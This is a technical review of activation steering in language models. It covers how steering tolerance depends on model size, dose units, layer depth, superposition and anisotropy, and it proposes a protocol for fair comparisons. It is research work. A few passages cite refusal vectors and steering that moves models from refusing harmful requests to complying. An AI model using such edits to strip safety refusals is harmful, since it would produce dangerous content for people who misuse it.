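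In the main analysis, which used twice as many prompts per concept as the four-way comparison, the slope was again +0.31 per doubling, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.73. A slope of 0.31 adds up to about 1.4 over the four and a half doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models alone differ by 10.3. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the concepts but not for variation among models. An ordinary regression through the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope with an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3, which is compatible with a large effect of size in either direction. Wu and colleagues call the test underpowered and estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

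The test of five larger models used a coarser grid of two layers and three doses. The average effect was +22.9 in Gemma 2 27B, +7.1 in Qwen2.5 72B, +5.5 in Mistral Small 24B, +4.9 in Qwen3 32B and +4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. All five were clearly above zero, so steering still works at these sizes. The coarse grid had no dose below 0.5, so a model that responds best to weaker doses would score too low on it. This may explain why Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B scored lower than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (+11.0) and Qwen3 14B (+13.1). The models also rank differently by pass rate than by average effect. Gemma 2 27B had the largest effect but passed on only 54 percent of concepts, while Qwen2.5 72B passed on 88 percent.

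The audit does not measure tolerance, because it scores word probabilities, not generated text. The paper prints a few samples from Llama 3.1 8B. At a dose of 0.2, a push towards Paris moved a short story to a Parisian street and left it fluent. At 0.35, the model kept repeating "Parisian" and then "Paris France". The scored doses for Qwen3 ran from 0.25 to 4, so if other models and concepts behave similarly, most of those doses would ruin the text. The contrast can still be high at those doses, because a model that only repeats "Paris" still gives Paris a higher probability than Tokyo.

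### Choosing a unit of dose

Relative doses remove the largest differences between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push to the length of the individual token's activation. Rotation methods set an angle instead. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) offers a measure that covers them too, by comparing the activation before and after the edit:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

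ρ equals the dose for a simple addition and, for other edits, gives the size of the displacement on the same scale. In the paper, many effective settings had a fairly low ρ, and degenerate text was more common at high values.

The steering vector also needs a standard length. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared several refusal vectors in Tülu-3-8B, whose original lengths ranged from 2.8 to 5.9. Once scaled to length 1, the vectors all needed similar doses to change whether the model refused a typical prompt. Expressed as multiples of the original vectors, the same doses ranged from 0.82 to 2.46 on one set of harmful prompts. Longer vectors would have looked more efficient because each multiple moved the activations further.

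Doses that are equal relative to each model's activation length can still have different effects. In Pinto's tests, the dose that produced half the effect varied by a factor of 479 across six combinations of model and behaviour. Dividing the doses by activation length reduced this to a factor of 21.7. Without Gemma-3-12B, the factor was only 2.7, so a conversion that seems to work for several models can fail badly on another.

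*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* instead divides the size of the push by the typical distance between concepts inside the model. Suppose two models both have activations of length 100, but concepts are typically 10 apart in the first and 40 apart in the second. A push of 20 is a relative dose of 0.2 in both, but it covers two typical distances in the first model and half of one in the second. If the first model breaks sooner, it seems fragile when the models are compared by relative dose, but the distance between concepts suggests that it received a stronger push. The paper also reports how many answers changed at all, so that a push too weak to do anything doesn't count as evidence of resistance.

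### Comparing the same layer

The same layer number corresponds to different relative depths in models with different numbers of layers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used layer 20 for every single-layer method in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. That layer is 77 percent of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers but 48 percent of the way through the larger model's 42. A difference between the two models' results could come from the relative depth of the intervention as easily as from model size.

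Small differences in depth can matter near the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied one grid of coefficients, scaled by activation length, to individual features of a 2-billion-parameter model. Activations were about 75 long at layer 22 and 188 long at layer 24, so the pushes were 2.5 times as long at layer 24, where steering made the output incoherent. The paper attributes the incoherence to the larger pushes. But if the pushes grew in proportion to the activations, their relative size was the same at both layers, and pushes of the same relative size may do more harm closer to the output.

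In the study's 9-billion-parameter model, most features at layer 36 needed stronger coefficients than any in the grid. The small model therefore appears to break while the large one appears to resist. But the layer tested was 92 percent of the way through the small model and 86 percent of the way through the large one, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of depth.

### Edits at many layers add up

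The residual stream keeps what each layer adds to it, so repeated edits accumulate. Suppose an experimenter adds a steering vector of length 5 at every layer, always in the same direction. If nothing else changes, the additions total 140 in a model with 28 layers and 180 in one with 36. The second model receives nearly 30 percent more steering, even though the amount per layer is the same. In a real model, later layers may amplify or cancel part of what was added.

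A smaller model can have more layers than a larger one. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 36 layers for the 3-billion-parameter model and 28 for the 7-billion one. Vu and Nguyen rotated activations at two points in every layer, so the smaller model received more edits per token. The table combines these counts with the Llama layer counts from *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*.

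| Model | Layers | Edits per token | Output when every token was rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 72 | Often incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 56 | Coherent |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 96 | Coherent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 56 | Often incoherent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 64 | Coherent |

The extra edits could explain why Qwen2.5 3B broke and the 7B model did not, but they can't explain the whole pattern. The 14B model received the most edits and stayed coherent, and the smaller Llama model broke with fewer edits than the larger one received. The number of edits is also only a rough guide to the total dose, because each rotation sets an angle in the copy of the stream that enters a block and does not add a fixed vector to the stream itself.

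The effects of steering at several layers can accumulate and ruin an intervention. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) steered a Llama model towards six traits at four layers at once. With the full coefficient at each layer, alignment with the traits fell by 4.0 percentage points and perplexity rose by 142.6. With coefficients reduced by a square-root rule, alignment rose by 10.1 points and perplexity by only 3.2. In runs with frequent collapse, the text became repetitive while the length of the activation at the last layer barely changed, so that length isn't a reliable warning.

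*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) controls steering strength by changing the number of layers it edits. It uses a different kind of edit, which scales the keys that attention uses to find relevant tokens. Raising the scaling factor soon stopped having any further effect, while adding layers smoothly increased the total change in the model's activations.

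Matching the number of layers may still not equalise the dose, because an intervention can be spread across layers differently in different models. *First-Order Steering* (2026) calculates a separate vector for each layer, and the vectors' lengths show where the intervention is concentrated. In its Gemma model, the intervention was spread across the layers to a similar degree for all three behaviours. In its Qwen model, the intervention was more concentrated for sophisticated language than for the other two behaviours. Whether steering at every layer helped also depended on the model.

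### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is a convenient measure of damage, but it is unreliable when computed on the steered text. Repetition can lower it, as it did for Gemma 3 1B in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) notes that original writing can raise it because the wording is unusual. Perplexity also varies with the kind of answer. Vu and Nguyen found that it fell below normal as they steered models from refusing harmful requests towards complying, because harmful answers were more predictable to the models than refusals.

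Measuring the steered model's perplexity on fixed human text avoids this problem, because repetition in its own output can't improve the score. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) did this with Wikipedia articles while steering layers 19 to 32. At strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, perplexity was 5.2, 7.3 and 13.9 for a vector taken from the last token of the prompt, and 8.0, 48 and 276 for one taken from the tokens of the response. Random vectors left perplexity near normal, which suggests that testing with them alone would overstate a model's tolerance to steering.

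Loss on fixed text doesn't show what the model writes, and automated judges can misread its output. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that safety classifiers may count meaningless text as successful steering. If small models collapse more often, such a classifier could make them seem easier to steer.

Benchmark scores introduce a different bias, because small models usually have less accuracy to lose. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, steering lowered Llama 8B's accuracy on four-option questions by 17.8 percentage points and Llama 70B's by 12.1. Guessing would score 25 percent. Without steering, the small model scored 39 points above that and the large one about 60, so steering removed 46 percent of the small model's advantage over guessing and 20 percent of the large model's. The raw losses already showed a size effect, and correcting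 for chance makes it larger. The same correction can reveal a size effect when raw losses are equal.

Yang and colleagues' SteerScope suite compares 23 steering and baseline methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using up to 500 concepts and 15 measures. One measure records how clearly an answer expresses the target concept. Eleven track side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, maths, social bias and refusals. The other three test whether steering carries over to prompts in other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

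For each side effect, the suite subtracts the steered score from the unsteered one, reverses the sign where a lower score is better, and divides by the full range of the scale. The composite is the average of the eleven results, so 0.10 means that scores worsened by an average of a tenth of their range. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and any activation method that expressed the concept more clearly than a prompt did also had a worse composite. At its selected strength, one learned method that edits every layer raised concept expression on a two-point scale by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model. Its side effects were almost equal in the two models, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

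However, the composite can hide collapse. If fluency fell from perfect to zero and nothing else changed, the composite would rise by only 0.09. Yang and colleagues also suspect that damage is harder to see in the 2B model because it may fail many of the harder questions even before steering. Their separate scores are more informative about tolerance. With a difference-of-means vector, the 2B model lost 0.26 points of fluency out of 2 on English prompts and 0.58 points on prompts in four other languages, so a model can appear sound on one set of prompts while already degrading on another.

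### Potency and maximum effect

A model that responds weakly to a given dose might need a stronger push to reach the same result, or it might never reach it. These are differences in potency (the dose at which half the effect appears) and in maximum effect. Suppose two models can both be steered completely, with half-effect doses of 0.1 and 0.2, and that their responses follow this curve, where c is the dose and m is the half-effect dose:

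effect = 1 / (1 + (m/c)²)

At a dose of 0.1, the first model shows 50 percent of the effect and the second 20 percent, so the first seems two and a half times as steerable. At a dose of 1, the models look alike, at 99 and 96 percent. Ali and colleagues tested only one strength, so the decline they found across Llama 2 sizes could reflect a similar loss of potency, meaning that the same effect requires a higher dose.

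Pinto found this problem when comparing the same models in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents. Researchers often summarize such a comparison by dividing the effect in agents by the effect in chat. In all five cases where Pinto could calculate this ratio across a range of doses, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, so depending on the dose, a researcher could report that steering was much weaker in agents or slightly stronger. The fitted maximum effects were almost identical in the two settings, but the doses needed to reach half the maximum often differed.

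Changes in potency also need to be expressed as ratios. The half-effect dose was about 38 percent lower for the agent than for chat in both Gemma-3-12B and one test on Qwen2.5-7B, but the raw differences were 886 units and 12 units respectively.

### Sizes differ in more than size

Models in one family are usually trained separately, and their designs can change with size. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters use the same table to read tokens in and to score them at the output, while larger ones use two separate tables. The Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters also share one table, and the 8-billion-parameter model doesn't. The 3-billion-parameter models that broke under rotation therefore differed from the larger models in their families in this way as well as in size. There is no evidence that sharing the table lowers tolerance, but a comparison within either family can't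 rule it out.

Post-training can vary as well. Wu and colleagues used base versions of Qwen3 and chat versions of Llama. They tested for a trend only in Qwen3 so that all the models came from one family.

### A fair test of tolerance

The following protocol combines the controls from these studies. The specific thresholds are suggestions.

1. Select at least two size ladders, meaning families released at several sizes, with four or more models in each. Use only base versions or only chat versions. Record the layer count, width, embedding design and training data of every model.

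2. Build vectors for at least 20 concepts from the same texts in every model, and scale them to length 1. Check on new texts that each vector has more effect on its concept than random vectors do. Keep the random vectors as a second test of tolerance.

3. Choose the layer on held-out concepts, as a share of total depth. Discard settings that ruin the text before comparing their effects. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), for example, kept only settings with an average coherence above 2.5 out of 5. If the best layer is at the edge of the search range, extend the range. (In the Qwen3 audit, the chosen layer was the deepest one available.) Repeat the test at one common relative depth to see whether the choice of layer affects the result.

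4. Edit a single layer. If the method requires several, compare the activation at the last edited layer with and without steering, and report that total displacement along with the number of edits.

5. Test doses from about 0.02 to 2, each no more than double the one before, with extra doses close to the point of collapse. Report them relative to activation length and also relative to the typical distance between concepts.

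6. At every dose, generate long answers to the same prompts with the same sampling settings. Classify each answer as sound or collapsed, then record the type of collapse, as the *Typhoon* study does with a judge model. Check a sample by hand. Measure loss on fixed human text, accuracy above chance and the target behaviour separately.

7. Define tolerance before looking at the results. One option is the highest dose at which the share of collapsed answers is no more than 10 percentage points above the unsteered share. Repeat the analysis with limits of 5 and 20 points. Once the limit is known, look for the strongest effect below it, which is the order that Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend for choosing a strength.

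8. Report the half-effect dose, the maximum effect before collapse and the tolerance. Fit the curve only to doses below collapse. Then divide the tolerance by the half-effect dose. A unit that overstates one model's doses by a factor of three triples both numbers and leaves their ratio unchanged, so this measure of the usable range doesn't depend on the unit.

9. Estimate how the logarithm of tolerance changes with each doubling of size, with an interval that reflects variation between models as well as between concepts. State the smallest trend that the test could have detected. Five models from one family will rarely be enough, because a single unusual model can determine the slope.

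## Superposition: pushing one feature disturbs others

Small models may tolerate less steering because they have fewer dimensions in which to keep their features apart. A feature is a property of the text, such as "this is in French" or "this request is harmful", that the model represents as a direction in its activations. A model with a width of 3,072 can have at most 3,072 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing the activations along one also changes others. Researchers call representing more features than dimensions superposition, and they call the unwanted changes interference.

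This explanation predicts only a modest advantage for larger models. The advantage is too small to account by itself for a break between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and it could disappear if larger models also represent more features.

### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Three fit best when they are 120 degrees apart. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 at 120 degrees, so a push of 10 along one feature lowers each of the other two by 5. In three dimensions, four directions can point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with overlaps of −0.33, so the same push lowers the other three by only 3.3. Crowding more features into the plane makes the disturbance worse. With five features arranged as a regular pentagon, a push of 10 along one raises its two neighbours by 3.1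 and lowers the other two by 8.1.

Overlap does a network little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the three spokes. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 10, the other two each read as −5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the error completely. But if all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this from a case where none is active.

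Steering undermines this protection because it activates a feature on tokens where it would normally be absent. If two features point in opposite directions and each is active on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the other, they normally coincide on one token in 10,000. If an experimenter pushes along the first feature at every token, the two conflict whenever the second is active, which is one token in 100, or 100 times as often.

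### Why overlap shrinks with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied the effect of width in a toy model adapted from one by the AI company Anthropic. Each input x is a list of n feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is its width, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row i of the matrix W, written wᵢ below, is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of trained offsets. Training reduces the squared difference between y and x. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

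The researchers controlled superposition with weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights. With ordinary weight decay, the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, and dropped the rest, which is called weak superposition. When they reversed the term so that it drew every row of weights towards length 1, the network represented all the features and let them overlap, which is called strong superposition. The reconstruction error then fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, whether feature frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law or in a straight line.

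In an m-dimensional space, a direction of length 1 has m components whose squares add up to 1, so the average squared component is 1/m. The overlap between two directions is the component of one along the other. If the directions spread evenly through the space, the average squared overlap is therefore 1/m and a typical overlap is about 1/√m.

No arrangement can do much better when features far outnumber dimensions. The largest overlap between any two of n directions obeys a lower bound:

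max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane and 0.33 for four directions in three dimensions, so the spokes and the tetrahedron are the best possible arrangements. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0153, slightly below 1/√m, which is 0.0156.

At most about m²/2 directions can all meet this bound. In the trained toy models, roughly that many frequent features had overlaps close to the bound. Rarer features overlapped more with one another, and some of those overlaps hardly shrank as width grew. A steering target that seldom appears in the training text might be one of these rarer features, in which case extra width would help it less.

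To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, whose direction is its row in the table that converts the final activation into token scores. They tested models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The vocabularies are much larger than the widths, yet no token's row had length zero, so the models represent all their tokens in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, but the data were too noisy to fit a line. Prediction error fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91, close to the toy model's 1.

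This is good evidence of superposition in the output table. But steering usually targets concepts in the middle layers, and Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements do not show what causes the error in the rest of the network. Randomly chosen directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the trend is weak evidence of how a model arranges its features.

### What the law predicts for steering

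Let wⱼ · h be the reading of feature j in activation h. A push of length α along feature 1 changes it to:

wⱼ · h′ = wⱼ · h + α(w₁ · wⱼ)

Unrelated features typically overlap by 1/√m, so pushing one by α moves another up or down by about α/√m. The table shows this estimate for four Llama 3 models.

| Parameters | Width | Typical overlap | Movement of an unrelated feature for a push of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
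| 1B | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 3B | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| 8B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 70B | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.11 |

The typical overlap falls by 13 percent between the 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, and by half across the whole table. The formula produces no sharp change near 7 billion parameters.

A threshold could still turn a small difference in overlap into a large difference in damage. Small movements may have no effect on later layers, because a ReLU with a negative offset also cuts off small positive values. Suppose, for example, that each model has 100,000 features whose overlaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√m, and that movements below 5 percent of the activation's length have no effect on later layers. At a dose of 1, the push would raise about 280 unrelated features above the threshold in the 3-billion-parameter model, 69 in the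 8-billion one and fewer than one in the 70-billion one. The damage would also start abruptly, since a dose of 0.8 would raise only about 27 features above the threshold in the 3-billion model.

An experiment at a single dose could therefore show one model breaking and the other not. Testing a range of doses would show how close their tolerances are. In this calculation, the damage depends only on the dose divided by √m, so whatever level of damage breaks the models, the dose they tolerate grows with the square root of width. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model at a dose of 1.15 is disturbed exactly as much as the 3-billion-parameter model at a dose of 1.

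Liu and colleagues found that parameter count grows as roughly the 2.5th power of width. Tolerance should then grow as about the fifth root of parameter count, or 15 percent for each doubling of model size and 58 percent for a tenfold increase. An experimenter who doubles the dose at each step would miss the difference between neighbouring model sizes.

The rotation experiments by Vu and Nguyen show a larger difference between models than the square-root rule predicts. Qwen2.5 3B, with a width of 2,048, had raised perplexity over more than half the circle, while Qwen2.5 7B, with a width of 3,584, stayed coherent throughout. Under the rule, the larger model has 32 percent more tolerance. Rotating an activation by an angle δ moves it by 2|p| sin(δ/2), where p is its component in the plane of rotation. If the smaller model breaks whenever the rotation exceeds 90 degrees, which covers half the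 circle, the larger one should break beyond about 139 degrees. It would still fail over an arc of 83 degrees, but Vu and Nguyen reported no such arc.

This calculation assumes that both models have the same share of their activations in the plane. A smaller share in the 7-billion-parameter model could close the gap. The other model that broke, Llama 3.2 3B, is harder to reconcile with the theory because it is nearly as wide as Qwen2.5 7B and its typical overlap is only 8 percent larger.

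### More features can cancel the benefit of width

These predictions assume a fixed number of features, but larger models probably represent more. If we push one feature by a length α, the squared movements of all the others add up to about α²n/m. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any set of directions, which implies that this sum is at least α²(n/m − 1) when averaged over the choice of steered feature.

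The total disturbance falls with width only if the number of features grows more slowly than the width. With 100,000 features, n/m is about 24 at a width of 4,096 and 12 at a width of 8,192, so doubling the width halves the total disturbance. If the number of features also doubles, the total stays the same. If the number grows with the square of the width, as the group of well-separated features does in the toy model, the total doubles.

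How quickly the number grows in real language models is unknown. In the toy model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that a narrow network represents only some of the features, and that wider networks represent more until they represent them all. Before that point, some of the extra width goes to representing new features instead of separating the old ones. The change is continuous, which is another reason not to expect a sharp break at one model size.

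A constant dose means a longer push in a model with longer activations. With the average lengths that Bhandari and Wade measured, a dose of 0.5 is a push of 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, which would move an unrelated feature by roughly 0.07, and a push of about 134 in Qwen2.5 7B, which would move one by roughly 2.2. This doesn't make the Qwen model more fragile if its features are also proportionally stronger.

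A fairer comparison sets the movement against the strength of the features that a token is using. If k features are active with equal strength and nearly perpendicular directions, each has a strength of about ‖h‖/√k. For a dose c:

movement ÷ strength of an active feature ≈ c√(k/m)

With 100 active features and a dose of 0.5, the movement is 9.0 percent of an active feature's strength at a width of 3,072 and 7.8 percent at 4,096. The wider model loses this advantage if the number of active features grows in proportion to the width. The ratio of active features to width also matters in *Emergent phases of superposition*, where the width needed to represent every feature grows about linearly with the number active at once, apart from a logarithmic factor.

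### Real overlaps are not random

The 1/√m estimate assumes that features spread evenly in all directions. But features that often occur together may point in similar directions, and activations may also cluster around a common mean. When steering one feature, the other features closest to it in direction matter most because they change the most.

*Look Before You Steer* measured such neighbours among features related to refusal, using sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The average overlap with a feature's 50 nearest neighbours was 0.194 in the smaller model and 0.212 in the larger one, and the average overlap with the single nearest neighbour was 0.392 and 0.400. For random directions in spaces of the same widths, 2,304 and 3,584, the average over the 50 nearest would be about 0.06 and 0.05. The larger model had slightly more overlap than the smaller one, although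 its greater width should have given it 20 percent less.

The evidence against a width effect is weak, however. These averages cover only 100 features in the smaller model and 75 in the larger one, and the study used the same layer number in both models, which is a different relative depth in each. The size of the autoencoder also matters more than the size of the model. When the autoencoder for the same layer of the 2-billion-parameter model had four times as many features, the average overlap between a feature and its 50 nearest neighbours rose from 0.194 to 0.323.

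Overlap can make steering easier. Features with closer neighbours generally needed smaller pushes to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, with rank correlations of −0.29 in the 2-billion-parameter model and −0.55 in the 9-billion one. The neighbours of easily steered features were also 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features, so a push seems to have moved several refusal features together. In Qwen3 8B, however, the features that never reached the target tended to be those with close neighbours. The study didn't measure side effects, so it can't show whether crowding also lowers tolerance.

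A steering vector may disturb unrelated features because it contains them. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) split steering vectors into autoencoder features and found an average of 104 positively active features unrelated to the task. Steering worked significantly better with only about 16 to 20 relevant features. If 120 perpendicular features had equal shares in a vector, a push of length α would move each by about 0.09α. That is almost six times the movement that typical overlap would cause in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it doesn't depend on the model's width.

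Random vectors are the hardest case for the simple theory to explain. A random direction has the same average squared overlap with every feature, 1/m, so a random push should cause as much general interference as a real steering vector of the same length. But in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, random vectors left perplexity near normal, while one of the real vectors raised it sharply. If the vectors were equally long, the damage must depend on which features a vector moves and how strongly later layers respond to them, not just on how many features share the space.

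### Measuring changes in other features

Vu and Nguyen's small models produced refusals in foreign languages, mainly Chinese for Qwen2.5 3B and various languages for Llama 3.2 3B. They inferred from this that features were interfering with each other, and concluded that limited capacity had entangled several features in the plane of rotation. But they did not measure any language feature, and a damaged model might also switch to another language because it was common in its training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists entanglement as one of several hypotheses. Another is that prompts need different steering strengths.

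This interpretation is easy to test. A researcher could train a simple classifier to recognise Chinese from a model's activations on ordinary text, then track the classifier's score for Chinese while rotating activations towards refusal. If interference is the cause, the score should rise before the model's output changes language, and rise more in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 7-billion one.

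Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, directly measured how steering one feature changes others. Duan steered 300 autoencoder features in each of four models by adding the feature's direction, multiplied by 1, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Duan then used a second autoencoder, one layer later in Pythia and two to four layers later in the other three models, to count the other features that changed by more than 0.05. Duan divided that count by the total change in the model's token scores so that features with a strong effect on the output would not automatically look worse.

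Duan also tried to predict which features would steer cleanly. The table gives the average number of features that moved per unit of output change for the groups predicted to be cleanest and messiest. The last column gives the rank correlation between the number of features that moved and a prediction based only on the geometry of the feature directions.

| Model | Average overlap with nearest features | Features moved per unit of output change, clean and messy groups | Correlation with geometric prediction |
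|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.369 | 0.68 and 0.71 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 0.390 | 3.49 and 4.01 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.184 | 0.43 and 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.21 and 0.28 | 0.54 |

Within three of the four models, geometry helped predict how many other features a push would disturb. In GPT-2, pushing features with closer neighbours disturbed more of the others, as the theory predicts. In Pythia, geometry alone barely helped, and a feature's direct effect on token scores was a better predictor.

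The table can't establish a trend with size, although the largest model also had the fewest moved features per unit of output change. GPT-2 had more than five times as many as Pythia, and both are very small, so something other than size has a large effect. The four models come from different families and use three types of autoencoder. Because the study did not vary family and autoencoder type independently, Duan treats the models as four separate settings. The same multiplier also gives each model a different dose, and a movement of 0.05 may be large in one autoencoder and trivial in another.

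A proper comparison would need the same controls as a fair test of tolerance, and autoencoders of the same type trained on the same text. Each autoencoder would need two versions, one with a fixed number of features and one with more features for wider models, because the measured overlap depends heavily on that choice. Researchers would express each feature's movement as a multiple of its normal variation. They would measure it at the steered layer and again several layers later to separate the overlap from its effects on later processing.

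Autoencoders learn from ordinary activations, so their measurements become less reliable as steering pushes the model towards collapse. Researchers could therefore measure interference at low doses and check whether it predicts the dose at which each model breaks.

Even a strong correlation would not show that interference causes the collapse. To test this, researchers could find the unrelated features that move most in a small model, remove their directions from the steering vector, and rescale the vector to its original length. As a control, they would do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features. If only the targeted removal keeps the model coherent at steering strengths that used to break it, and the intended behaviour still changes as much as before, interference is at least part of the cause.

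## Anisotropy: when activations share one direction

The dose of a push is its size relative to the whole activation, but most of that activation may be the same for every text. In many language models, a sentence about the capital of France and a sentence about the speed of light produce activations that point in nearly the same direction. Researchers call this anisotropy. If only a small part of an activation distinguishes one text from another, a push that is small relative to the whole activation can be large relative to that part, and the model might break at a low dose.

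Anisotropy differs more between model families than between model sizes, so it may not explain why small models break sooner. The closest steering experiment also doesn't show the pattern we would expect if it did.

### Measuring anisotropy

The usual measure is the average cosine between activations of unrelated texts. For N activations, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, write it as:

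a = (1 / (N² − N)) · Σ (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different activations. A value of 1 means that all the activations point in the same direction. Simulations in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) illustrate that chance alone produces almost no alignment in a wide model.

Anisotropy has two overlapping sources. One is a large common mean. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each token's activation as a vector shared by the whole layer plus noise that varies by token. The other is a few dimensions with extreme values. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) examined four older 768-dimensional models, including GPT-2, and found that three dimensions supplied 81 to 99 percent of the average cosine similarity in their most anisotropic layers. The sources overlap because a dimension that is very large for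 every text is also part of the common mean.

Newer models also have such entries, usually called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in every model family it examined, including Llama 2 and Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters. An activation typically has fewer than ten of them, and they can be several orders of magnitude larger than its other entries.

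Measured anisotropy depends heavily on which vectors researchers compare. Suppose single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, so the common mean and the varying part contribute equally to the squared length. Averaging 100 independent tokens keeps the mean intact but divides the squared length of the varying part by 100, which raises the cosine between two such averages to 0.99. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares two kinds of vector in a Mamba network, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999 in the final state but only 0.453 in the averaged token outputs. Comparisons of anisotropy across model sizes must therefore use the same kind of vector.

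### Why a shared direction could lower tolerance

An activation can be split into the average over many texts, μ, and the part that is particular to the current text, x:

h = μ + x

Assume that all activations have about the same length, and that x is unrelated to μ and to the x of any other text. The product of two activations then averages ‖μ‖². Dividing by their lengths gives an average cosine of a ≈ ‖μ‖² / ‖h‖². Since μ and x are at right angles on average, Pythagoras gives the length of the varying part:

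‖x‖ ≈ √(1 − a) · ‖h‖

A push with dose c has length c‖h‖, so its size relative to x is c / √(1 − a).

The first step implies that the average cosine is the square of the mean's share of the length, and measurements in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) agree well with this. In StarEncoder, the mean's share ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 across layers. Squaring it gives 0.94 to 0.98, the same as the measured range of cosines. For CodeLlama, squaring gives 0.72 to 0.98, and the measured range was 0.74 to 0.97.

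The next table applies the formula to a dose of 0.05. The cosines come from Jeong's *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, which measured them on 20 neutral factual sentences in four instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Average cosine | Varying part as a share of total length | Dose of 0.05 relative to the varying part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.988 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
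| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.845 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.808 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.686 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

In Gemma 3, a push of 5 percent of the activation's length is nearly half as long as the part of the activation that varies between sentences. In Llama 3.2, a 5 percent push is less than a tenth as long as that part. If collapse depends on the size of the push relative to the part that varies, Gemma 3 should break at about a fifth of the percentage that breaks Llama 3.2.

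But a push that is large relative to x should also change the target behaviour at a lower dose, so the half-effect dose and the tolerance would fall by the same factor. Their ratio, which measures the usable range, would stay the same. Anisotropy could therefore make a model look fragile at a fixed relative dose without making it harder to steer well.

The problem also depends on the unit used to measure the intervention's strength. The common mean μ cancels out of a difference-of-means vector, so the vector's length tends to follow the variation in x. Adding the raw vector with a coefficient of 1 or 2 therefore already adjusts the intervention to the model's anisotropy to some degree. Rescaling the vector to a fixed share of ‖h‖, as is usual in fair comparisons, removes that adjustment.

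A large common mean might even reduce the damage from a push of a given size relative to x, because it limits how much normalisation shrinks the original content. Without anisotropy, a push at right angles to h and as long as x has a dose of 1, and RMSNorm then leaves 71 percent of the original content. With an average cosine of 0.988, the same push relative to x has a dose of only 0.11, and more than 99 percent of the original content remains. The later layers still receive an unusual signal as strong as the text's own.

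### Nine small models steered towards emotions

The April 2026 emotion-steering study offers a partial test. Jeong steered the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and the base and instruction-tuned versions of four other models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. To get a vector for each of 20 emotions, Jeong subtracted the mean middle-layer activation for neutral text from the mean for text about that emotion, then scaled the result to length 1. The emotional text was either stories the model wrote or short passages it read.

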